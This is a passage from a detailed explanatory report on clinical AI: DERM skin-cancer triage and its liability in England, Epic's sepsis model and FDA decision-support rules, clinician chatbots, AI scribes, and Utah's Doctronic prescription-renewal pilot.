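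Suppose family doctors refer 10,000 patients. DERM cannot assess about a quarter of lesions, such as those under hair or on the soles of the feet, which leaves 7,500 patients. If 6 per cent of those have cancer and DERM catches 97 per cent of the cancers, it would miss about 14. If it also cleared 42 per cent of the patients without cancer, the rate in the company's economic model, it would discharge about 2,975 people including those 14, so roughly one in 200 of those discharged would have cancer. Many of the missed cancers would probably be slow-growing and rarely spread, but a missed melanoma can be fatal.

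*Fully autonomous AI clinical decision making* (2025), a lawyer's article from Bevan Brittan, repeats the more impressive figure that DERM is 99.8 per cent accurate at ruling out cancer. This is the share of cleared patients who do not have cancer, not the share of cancers caught. Because only 6 per cent of patients have cancer, a program that discharged people at random would score about 94 per cent on the same measure.

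### What a second reader costs

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second reader, a clinician who checks each discharge, and to let DERM work alone once staff trust the arrangement. NICE's assessors estimated that a second reader would raise the share of cancers caught from 95 to about 98 per cent. But second readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40 to 50 per cent of DERM's discharges.

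In the example of 10,000 referrals, a second reader would catch about 14 more cancers and return between 1,200 and 1,500 patients to the urgent service, or roughly 100 patients for each extra cancer. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different sites. A service with too few dermatologists would want to drop the second reader to reduce the number of urgent patients, but a patient might want to keep the second reader in case the first missed a cancer.

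Skin Analytics charges £30 per assessment and another £17 if one of its own dermatologists does the second reading. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* lists 25 NHS partners but does not separate those using DERM alone from those with a second reader. Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust that began with a pilot in 2022, now lets DERM discharge patients without a dermatologist's review, according to the company's *Autonomous AI in action* (2025). Under its ten-year health plan, the government aims to make this kind of software standard in dermatology by 2028–29, subject to NICE's approval.

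It is not yet clear whether DERM saves dermatologists much time. It recognises only a few harmless conditions, so a patient with something else, such as psoriasis, may just move from the urgent queue to the slower one. NICE has asked the company for evidence on this.

### Who pays when DERM misses a cancer

A patient whose cancer DERM missed would most likely sue the NHS trust. The trust remains the defendant, but NHS Resolution, the public body that runs the health service's indemnity scheme, handles the claim and pays the costs. The individual dermatologist does not pay. Trusts fund the scheme, and those with fewer and cheaper claims contribute less, so a trust still has some reason to avoid mistakes.

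NHS Resolution has confirmed in guidance that the scheme covers care involving AI. It advises trusts to use contracts to ensure that the manufacturer is insured and that they can recover money from it. It also warns that product liability law may not cover delayed harm, which matters because a cancer may take years to be discovered.

A trust that hands the decision to software is still responsible for it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of senior lawyers, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), trusts that use AI have a non-delegable duty of care, meaning they remain answerable for work they pass to someone else.

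But the patient still has to prove negligence, unlike a patient in Sweden. The usual English test, known as Bolam, is whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. A trust that used DERM as NICE recommends could argue that it met this test. The patient would have a better case if the trust had used a blurred photograph or skipped the second reading for someone with brown skin. If DERM simply missed a cancer, as it does with about 3 per cent of them, there may be no negligence to prove, and the patient might get no compensation.

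NHS Resolution's guidance also doesn't fit autonomous use well. It tells clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision, although it accepts that regulators may authorise some software to replace a clinician's judgment. Dan Morris argues in Bevan Brittan's article that the law cannot fairly blame individual clinicians for decisions they had no part in, and he expects disputes between patients, health providers and developers instead. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports that the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warned in June 2026 that staff could carry the whole legal responsibility for defective AI. This is a more serious worry for a doctor in private practice than for an NHS hospital dermatologist, whose employer is the defendant.

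### The New York dispute

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a panel on 25 March 2026, he claimed that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge (Hall, *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists*, 2026). He wanted AI to read scans first and radiologists to see only the abnormal ones (Tech Newsday, *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work*, 2026). That is close to how ChestLink works. He also expected major savings.

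Radiologists objected quickly. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful in a talk on 12 April, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for the software company Rad AI, gave the fullest reply in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. He argues that most programs look for one finding on one type of scan, while a radiologist considers the whole image and the patient's history. He also puts radiologists' salaries at less than 1 per cent of hospitals' operating costs, which would limit the savings from replacing them.

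Seth's main argument is that if no radiologist reads a scan, the hospital, the doctor who ordered it and the software company can each blame the others, and that companies' terms disclaim responsibility for diagnosis. Such terms are usual, but a company can change them. Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for IDx-DR's results, so a hospital could demand the same from the maker of an X-ray reader.

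Katz's "great deal" is hard to reconcile with Danish figures showing that ChestLink cleared only 8.5 per cent of hospital X-rays. AI could clear a larger share of screening mammograms because nearly all are normal, but in the MASAI trial a radiologist still read every one. Katz and Seth also both have a stake in the question, since Katz has to pay radiologists and Seth's company makes software for them.

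### Permission, shortage or damages?

Katz blames regulation for keeping radiologists in place, while Seth points to the question of who would be responsible. England allows AI to read skin photographs autonomously but not X-rays, which makes it a useful test. The table adds the two closest American cases.

| Task | Who usually pays damages | May software's result stand alone? | Autonomous use |
|---|---|---|---|
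| Chest X-rays, England | NHS trust, through the state scheme | No | None |
| Skin lesions, England | NHS trust, through the state scheme | Yes | At least one trust |
| Chest X-rays, United States | Insurers of doctors and hospitals | No authorised product | None |
| Diabetic eye photographs, United States | Maker of IDx-DR, by contract | Yes | Few patients |

In England, DERM may discharge patients but ChestLink may not report alone, because the law requires a human to evaluate an X-ray. That law does not apply to the smartphone photographs DERM reads, which involve no radiation. Staff shortages and the source of damages cannot explain the difference, since the health service is short of both radiologists and dermatologists and the same scheme pays for mistakes by either.

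The two tasks differ in other ways. A chest X-ray can show dozens of diseases, while DERM has to answer a narrower question, and NICE has recommended DERM. But the radiation law applies regardless of difficulty, so a human would also have to evaluate an X-ray of a broken finger.

The low uptake of IDx-DR shows that permission alone does not produce wide use. DERM was easier to introduce because the NHS already had staff photographing skin lesions in many areas and pays the dermatologists whose time the software might save. The NHS also had a shortage of dermatologists, which gave it another reason to try the software.

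The effect of damages is harder to isolate. State indemnity probably makes English doctors more willing to accept DERM, but no American hospital has had the chance to refuse an X-ray reader over liability, because the FDA has not authorised one. If it did, Katz's hospitals would still have to satisfy New York's licensing rules, give up the insurers' fees for a radiologist's interpretation, and find a maker willing to pay damages for missed tumours. A missed tumour would usually cost that maker far more than a missed case of retinopathy would cost Digital Diagnostics.

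## Sepsis alerts, clinical chatbots and AI scribes

American hospitals cannot buy software that reads X-rays without a radiologist, but they can use many programs that advise doctors and have had no FDA review. Congress allowed this in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software industry had pressed for the change because it feared that the FDA was about to regulate medical software broadly, according to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018). The five exclusions include business software, such as billing and scheduling systems, and clinical decision support, which gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient.

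### The four tests in the Cures Act

Decision-support software escapes device regulation only if it passes all of these tests:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
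3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Programs that read mammograms, retinal photographs or ECGs always fail the legal test because they analyse images or signals. Apps that advise patients fail because their users are not health professionals. For most other software, the outcome depends on whether the maker intends clinicians to be able to check the software's reasoning, regardless of whether they do. A company that believes its product passes can sell it without asking the FDA.

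### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA at first interpreted the exemption strictly. Its September 2022 guidance was significantly narrower than its 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. In January 2026 the agency replaced the 2022 guidance without first seeking public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The table compares the 2022 and 2026 versions of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

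| Issue | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives one recommendation | A device | Still fails the tests, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk scores for a specific disease | A device | The FDA will leave some longer-term scores alone |
| Time-critical decisions | A device | A device |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single answer, and when time is short | More likely when time is short |
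| Explaining the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |

A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can now be sold without FDA review, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours needs FDA authorisation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA does not say how near-term a prediction must be to need authorisation. They also worry that risk scores without proper validation could harm patients.

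The FDA has promised not to enforce the rules against some single recommendations, but it can withdraw that promise and has not decided that they pass the tests. Covington notes that the agency does not explain how a developer should judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate. This is a serious gap because doctors often consult the software to answer that same question.

In 2022 the FDA argued that doctors are more likely to accept an answer shown alone than one shown in a list. Its 2026 guidance omits that argument but keeps another, that doctors in a hurry have no time to consider alternatives. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the FDA's only cited source on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper. That paper is weak evidence, but later experiments have found the same bias in doctors, and the FDA's decision to stop enforcing the rule does not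 make a single answer easier to question.

### How Epic's sepsis model spread

Sepsis kills more patients in American hospitals than almost anything else, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells the electronic records software that many hospitals use, released a model to predict sepsis. The model multiplied items from a patient's record by fixed weights, added them up and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. It updated every patient's score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold the hospital chose.

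About 170 hospitals and care providers adopted Epic's sepsis model without any FDA review, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. No central body monitored its performance or collected reports of harm. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* later reported that more than half of American hospitals used it. Hospitals earned no separate fee for the alerts, but Medicare's quality reporting covers sepsis care, so they had a reason to want help detecting sepsis. Hospitals that already used Epic's records software did not need to buy another company's system.

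Little independent evidence on Epic's sepsis model existed until Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

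At a threshold Epic recommended, the model raised alerts on 18 per cent of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of stays. In 1,000 stays, the model would therefore flag 180 patients, about 23 of whom had sepsis, and miss another 47 who had it. Clinicians had missed only about five of those 23.

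Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the fine-tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model, according to MedCity News (2021). The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Tests elsewhere support Epic's point about local differences, with AUCs ranging from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. That variation is a reason for every hospital to test the model before using it, but hospitals commonly did not.

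A later Michigan analysis of 77,000 patients found that the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the researchers counted its scores from the whole stay. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that this fell to 53 per cent, barely better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model used signs of treatment, such as antibiotics, as evidence of sepsis, so its scores partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions and gave false reassurance to any doctor who took them as a second opinion.

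### Epic's second version and its FDA-reviewed rivals

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the old version at every site. It still worked reasonably well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

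False alarms remained common, and a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from one hospital to another could be badly wrong. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

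*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 for the new version of Epic's model, which was run silently at nine Massachusetts hospitals. The AUC fell to 0.75 when only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common first step when sepsis is suspected, were counted, so the new version's scores may still partly reflect doctors' suspicions. The paper notes that Epic gives full details of how it developed the model only to its customers.

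The FDA considers sepsis alert software a device. Its 2022 guidance covered risk scores and urgent alarms, and the 2026 version still lists sepsis alerts as an example. But after the 2022 guidance, no hospital publicly turned off its sepsis software to comply, and the FDA took no public action against any hospital for using it.

Two companies did take their AI sepsis tools through FDA review. In 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route, making it the first such tool to be authorised, according to MedTech Dive. It calculates one score from 22 measurements, for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. In April 2026 the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's software, which grew out of work at Johns Hopkins University and monitors every adult patient continuously. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that the review took 420 days, about three times the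 median for AI devices in 2025.

The table compares Bayesian's results, from the FDA clearance summary, with Epic's. The last column is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

| Software | Share of sepsis caught | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first version, Michigan, 2018–19 | 33% | About 13% |
| Epic's second version, four health systems | 60%, set by the researchers | 13–26% |
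| Bayesian Health, four hospitals | 79% | 19% |

Bayesian caught more cases, but the comparison favours it because its study also counted flags raised up to a day after sepsis began, while the study of Epic's second version excluded late ones. Bayesian also missed its target of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that it caught more than 80 per cent of cases, but the FDA cleared it based on the evidence as a whole.

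Even after FDA review, the sepsis alarm is not usually right, but the review produced a public record of how often it is wrong, tests of whether clinicians understand it, and a plan to monitor it in use. Hospitals had none of these when they adopted Epic's first version. According to Medical Device Network, Bayesian also hoped clearance would help it obtain Medicare's temporary add-on payment starting in October 2026. The possibility of that payment gives makers at least one financial reason to seek review.

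It is less certain whether any of these alerts saves lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure deaths. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study of the Johns Hopkins system in which mortality was 18 per cent lower when clinicians acted promptly on the alert. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so some of the difference could be due to which patients or wards received a quick response.

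### Chatbots for doctors

OpenEvidence, the best-known American chatbot for doctors, searches medical literature and answers questions with citations. It is free to verified clinicians and earns its money from advertising, so a doctor can start using it without a hospital's approval or an insurer's payment. The company said in July 2025 that more than 40 per cent of American physicians used it daily and that it handled 8.5 million consultations a month. It reported about 18 million for December.

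A chatbot that answers typed questions from published research plausibly qualifies for the exemption, because it analyses no images and gives citations that the doctor can check. The FDA has not confirmed this. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance does not address chatbots for clinicians, or AI in general. The looser policy on single recommendations probably helps, since a chatbot often gives one answer. Urgent questions are harder to fit within the exemption, because a doctor can type one in an emergency whatever use the maker intended.

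OpenEvidence's terms treat its answers as information and leave medical decisions to the clinician, much like the HeartWise licence in the Alabama case. A doctor who follows a wrong answer is therefore the most likely defendant. The patient may never learn that the doctor used a chatbot, since nothing requires the doctor to record the question.

Stanford researchers reported in Nature Communications in 2025 that about 30 per cent of the statements from OpenAI's GPT-4o had no support in the sources it cited, even when it could search the web. A doctor would therefore have to open the sources to check an answer, which takes much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save. The researchers did not test OpenEvidence, and newer models may do better.

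Specialised products are not necessarily more accurate than general-purpose models. In December 2025, researchers at New York University reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outscored OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 test items, though exam-style questions are a limited guide to practice. When Mayo Clinic physicians tried OpenEvidence on five common chronic conditions, they rated its answers highly. But they found that it mostly confirmed what they already planned to do, which is the legally safe use that Price and colleagues described.

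A team led from Stanford and Harvard came closer to real practice by testing 31 models on 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The worst models gave advice that could cause severe harm in about 22 per cent of cases. Roughly three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a test. Citations do not help doctors catch omissions, because they only let a doctor check claims that the chatbot made.

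### AI scribes

An AI scribe records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, then drafts a visit note for the doctor to edit and sign. Covington reports that the FDA has treated some documentation software as administrative support, which does not have to pass the four tests. The boundary is less clear when a draft suggests a diagnosis. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will tolerate software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, but not if the software also analyses the scan.

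Scribes spread quickly. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, announced in 2024 that it would offer one at its 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. By the end of that year, its doctors' group in northern California had used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits and estimated that the scribes had saved about 15,800 hours of typing. The average saving was only 22 seconds per visit, though heavy users saved more.

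The journal NEJM AI published two randomised trials of AI scribes in late 2025. One, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's scribe, a rival called Nabla, or no scribe. The other, at the University of Wisconsin, gave 66 clinicians Abridge's scribe on staggered dates, so those still waiting served as the comparison group.

| Result | UCLA | Wisconsin |
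|---|---|---|
| How often clinicians used the scribe | About a third of visits | 38% of notes |
| Time writing notes | 9.5% less per note with Nabla; no clear change with Microsoft's | About 30 minutes less a day |
| Burnout | Modest improvement | Exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale |

The improvement in burnout is easier to believe than a large time saving. Clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their questionnaire answers, but burnout is partly about how the work feels. In a study of 263 clinicians at six health systems, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days with a scribe. That study had no comparison group, so it probably overstates the effect.

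Researchers at Tortus, a British AI scribe company, had clinicians check nearly 13,000 sentences that AI had written from medical conversations. They found invented content in 1.47 per cent of the sentences, and 44 per cent of these inventions were serious enough to affect care if nobody corrected them. If every sentence were equally likely to contain an invention, about one 30-sentence note in three would contain at least one, and about one in six would contain a serious one. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported occasionally seeing clinically significant mistakes, and the trial's researchers recorded one mild safety incident.

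A doctor is better placed to catch an AI scribe's errors than a radiologist is to catch a missed tumour, because the doctor heard the conversation. This advantage fades by the evening, when the doctor may be signing 20 drafts in a row. Once signed, a draft becomes the doctor's own account of the visit, and a patient's lawyer can use it as such. The doctor would find it difficult to explain in court why the note records an abdominal examination that never happened.

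Scribes can also pay for themselves. American insurers pay more for an office visit when the note shows it was complex, and a scribe may record problems that a tired doctor would have left out. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found that physicians who adopted a scribe billed about 1.8 more payment units a week. At Medicare's 2026 rate, that is about $60 a week, enough to cover a subscription of up to $260 a month. Part of the gain came from seeing more patients. The rest may correct an underpayment for work that doctors previously did without billing for it, or it may come from padded notes, in which case insurers and patients pay more for the same care.

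### State laws on reviewing AI-made records

Some states have begun to require by law that clinicians review AI output. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all records created with it, to a standard set by the state medical board, and to tell patients that they use it. The wording clearly covers a tool that suggests a diagnosis from the patient's record, but it is less clear whether it covers a scribe that only writes up what the doctor said.

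California gives clinicians an incentive to review AI-written messages. Since January 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to include a disclaimer unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Illinois allows therapists to use AI for notes and other support work, but they must review and take responsibility for its output, and they need the client's written consent to record a session.

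None of these laws sets a minimum time for the review or requires anyone to measure how many errors it catches. The record looks nearly the same whether a doctor reads every line or only clicks "sign", but the software usually logs how long the draft was open and what the doctor changed, and a regulator could ask for those logs. Careful reading also uses up time that the scribe saved, which was only 22 seconds per visit.

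### Does the exemption reward tools that doctors can check?

On paper, the FDA's rules favor software that doctors can check, to some extent. A program that warns of a dangerous drug combination and links to the drug's label is easy to check, and the FDA does not regulate it as a device. The 2026 guidance also describes software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram without showing which facts about the patient mattered most. The FDA counts that software as a device, even though the decision is not urgent and a doctor makes it.

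In practice, the maker decides whether its product qualifies, and the FDA rarely checks. A company can meet much of the guidance by publishing a description of its data, methods and test results. This helps a hospital choose a product but does little to help a doctor judge whether its advice is right for a particular patient. The 2026 revision reduces the detail expected, so the descriptions will be easier to read, but companies will also find it easier to write them for tools that nobody can really check.

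Another weakness of FDA review was that developers of sepsis alerts could avoid delay and embarrassment by skipping it. Hospitals kept using alerts that the FDA had not cleared and faced no visible consequences, while Bayesian Health spent almost 14 months in review and had to publish that it had missed its target.

Developers could test directly whether clinicians can check a tool by giving them a mix of right and wrong outputs under normal time pressure and counting how many wrong ones they reject. In its guidance, the FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to do usability testing.

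## AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah launched the first American programme meant to remove a doctor's sign-off from a treatment decision. A chatbot from Doctronic, a New York start-up, would eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, whereas a note drafted by an AI scribe has no effect until a doctor signs it. The programme covers about 190 common drugs and is open only to patients who already have a prescription from a clinician.

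The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described Doctronic as the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. Seven months later, doctors were still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, although early reports had made it sound as if the AI was already renewing prescriptions without that review.

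### What the sandbox law allows

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, which suspends specific state rules for one company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign each waiver. For medicine, that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

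The law requires each agreement to limit what the company may do and to set out safeguards, disclosures to consumers and reports for the office to audit. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the office may grant up to two 12-month extensions. The office can also end an agreement at any time, for any reason, which ends the waiver of the ordinary rules.

### Which rules Utah waived for Doctronic

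The state and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025. The published text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, is signed despite the word "Draft" in its title.

The Division agreed not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, lists unlicensed practice among the main legal concerns about the pilot. The Division also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promised to log every decision its software makes, but an injured patient may have to go to court to see the log.

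The most unusual waiver protects doctors. Every renewal goes to the pharmacy under the name and licence of a human physician. Once doctors stop reviewing each case, that physician will have approved the protocol the software follows, but not the individual prescription. The Division promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber. The promise covers only doctors who have no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. Read literally, it would not protect a doctor who phones a patient to check something.

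The Division has agreed not to enforce some of the licensing standards for these doctors when a doctor's name is on a prescription the doctor never saw. The standards themselves have not changed, and the office's public answers describe them as "untouched".

| Party | What the agreement changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Injured patient | Nothing | Can sue and use any other legal remedy |
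| Doctor named on the prescription | No licensing discipline for serving as named prescriber | Can still face a malpractice suit |
| Pharmacist | Learns that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor | Ordinary professional duties |
| Doctronic | No state enforcement for unlicensed practice | Civil and criminal liability, and federal law |
| The two state offices | Doctronic must cover claims against them that arise from its work | Can cancel the pilot |

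The indemnity in the last row protects the state offices, not patients. The pharmacist's position will also change more than the agreement indicates, because once renewals go out without a doctor's review, the pharmacist will be the only licensed person who sees a renewal before the patient takes the drug.

It is unclear who would be liable for a wrong renewal. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it, and courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, Michelle Mello of Stanford told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). A doctor who never dealt with the patient might also argue that they owed the patient no duty of care.

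Doctronic must report every month how many renewals its software approved and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about. The company has 30 days after the agreement ends to report any lawsuits and injuries. It must also report harm from a renewal, but only if it becomes aware of the harm. If a patient has a serious bleed three weeks after a renewal and goes to a hospital, the agreement doesn't require the hospital to tell Doctronic.

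### The disclaimer and the malpractice policy

The state preserved patients' right to sue, but Doctronic tried to take much of it away in its terms of service. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The company also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient who renewed three drugs every month would have paid $72 in six months, so the cap would have been $200.

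A court might have refused to enforce those terms, but they could still have discouraged a patient or a lawyer from suing. Four months into the pilot, the office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's later slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list clearer liability terms among its improvements to the pilot. The state now bars companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

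Doctronic also has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to company officials cited in Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The company calls it the first of its kind. Neither Medical Economics nor Marketplace names the insurer or gives the policy's coverage limit. It is also unclear whether the policy covers renewals that no doctor reviewed, or the doctors named on those renewals.

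The policy's limit on total payments matters more for software than for a doctor. A doctor's mistake usually harms one patient, but a software fault could lead to the same wrong renewal for hundreds of people before anyone noticed, and their combined claims might exceed the limit.

The state says in its public answers that companies must have such insurance, or insure themselves, before they enrol a patient. The October 2025 agreement does not mention insurance, so the requirement may have come later. A self-insured company pays claims from its own funds, which offers patients little security if the company is a start-up.

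### How a request becomes a refill

1. The patient opens a free account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
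4. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then recommends a refill for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist receives an order that identifies the AI as its source.

The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The patient can ask for a human doctor at any point.

The software may make this decision without the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied, but not a recent kidney test or a specialist's note about stopping a drug. The office concedes in its memo that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

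The memo argues that the usual ways of renewing a prescription are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refill requests with little individual review, although the office admits that national data on this are limited. A Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or accept a free video visit. About 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring either step could have excluded many of the people the pilot is supposed to help.

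That argument is reasonable for an allergy tablet but weaker for the riskiest drugs on the list. The memo defends the list partly on the grounds that it leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But it also proposes requiring test results for patients on three drugs that were on the list: apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. The office also wanted to drop flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and the state has since removed it along with the headache drug butalbital.

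### Three phases, described in different ways

The state planned to withdraw doctors from the process gradually, but accounts differ on how. The table compares the agreement with the state's letter to its medical board (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026) and a Fierce Healthcare report from seven months into the pilot (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

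| Account | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, October 2025 | A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes out, for the first 250 patients | A doctor reviews every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors review 5–10% each month |
| State's letter, April 2026 | A doctor approves every renewal first | A doctor reviews renewals soon after they go out | Doctors review a random sample |
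| Fierce Healthcare | A doctor reviews every case | The company checks a 10% sample | Random sampling |

The disagreement over phase two matters because the share of renewals doctors review limits how many unsafe ones they can find. If the software issued 1,000 renewals and 30 were unsafe, doctors who reviewed every case afterwards could find all 30, perhaps in time to phone the patients. A 10 per cent sample would include about three of them.

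The state has also changed the requirements for leaving phase one. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total, but now it must complete 250 in each group of medications and get the office's approval. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so if the groups match those classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of contraceptives would reveal little about how well the software handles blood thinners. But a group can still include many different drugs, so nearly all of the 250 renewals for heart and blood pressure drugs might be for a few common pills.

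In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement's first term was due to end in October, and the state said it had not yet decided whether to extend it. It is unclear whether the state did so, or whether any group of drugs had reached phase two by December 2026.

### The first five months of results

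The state published its first results in May. The table converts the percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Software recommends renewal** | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First doctor agrees | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| First doctor wants more information, second doctor approves | 6% | 43 |
| Neither doctor approves | 3% | 22 |
| **Software passes the case to a doctor** | 28% of requests | 280 |
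| Doctor agrees with that | 69% of these cases | 193 |
| Doctor finds it overcautious | 31% | 87 |

According to the state's slides, the doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. The results give this some support, since the second doctor usually thought the first had asked for unnecessary information. But the combined figure of 97 per cent is biased in the software's favour, because a second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but never lower it.

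Doctronic's own doctors reviewed each case using the information the chatbot had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a drug, or the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer would probably have missed it too. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give its size. If it were 250 requests, the 3 per cent that neither doctor approved would be seven or eight requests, too few for a reliable rate. The state has started an independent evaluation, but its slides include no findings.

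The results also measure agreement, not whether patients stayed well. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a doctor had approved every renewal in that period, so the lack of reports is little evidence of how safe the software would be alone. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, which the office considered unlikely to harm ordinary users.

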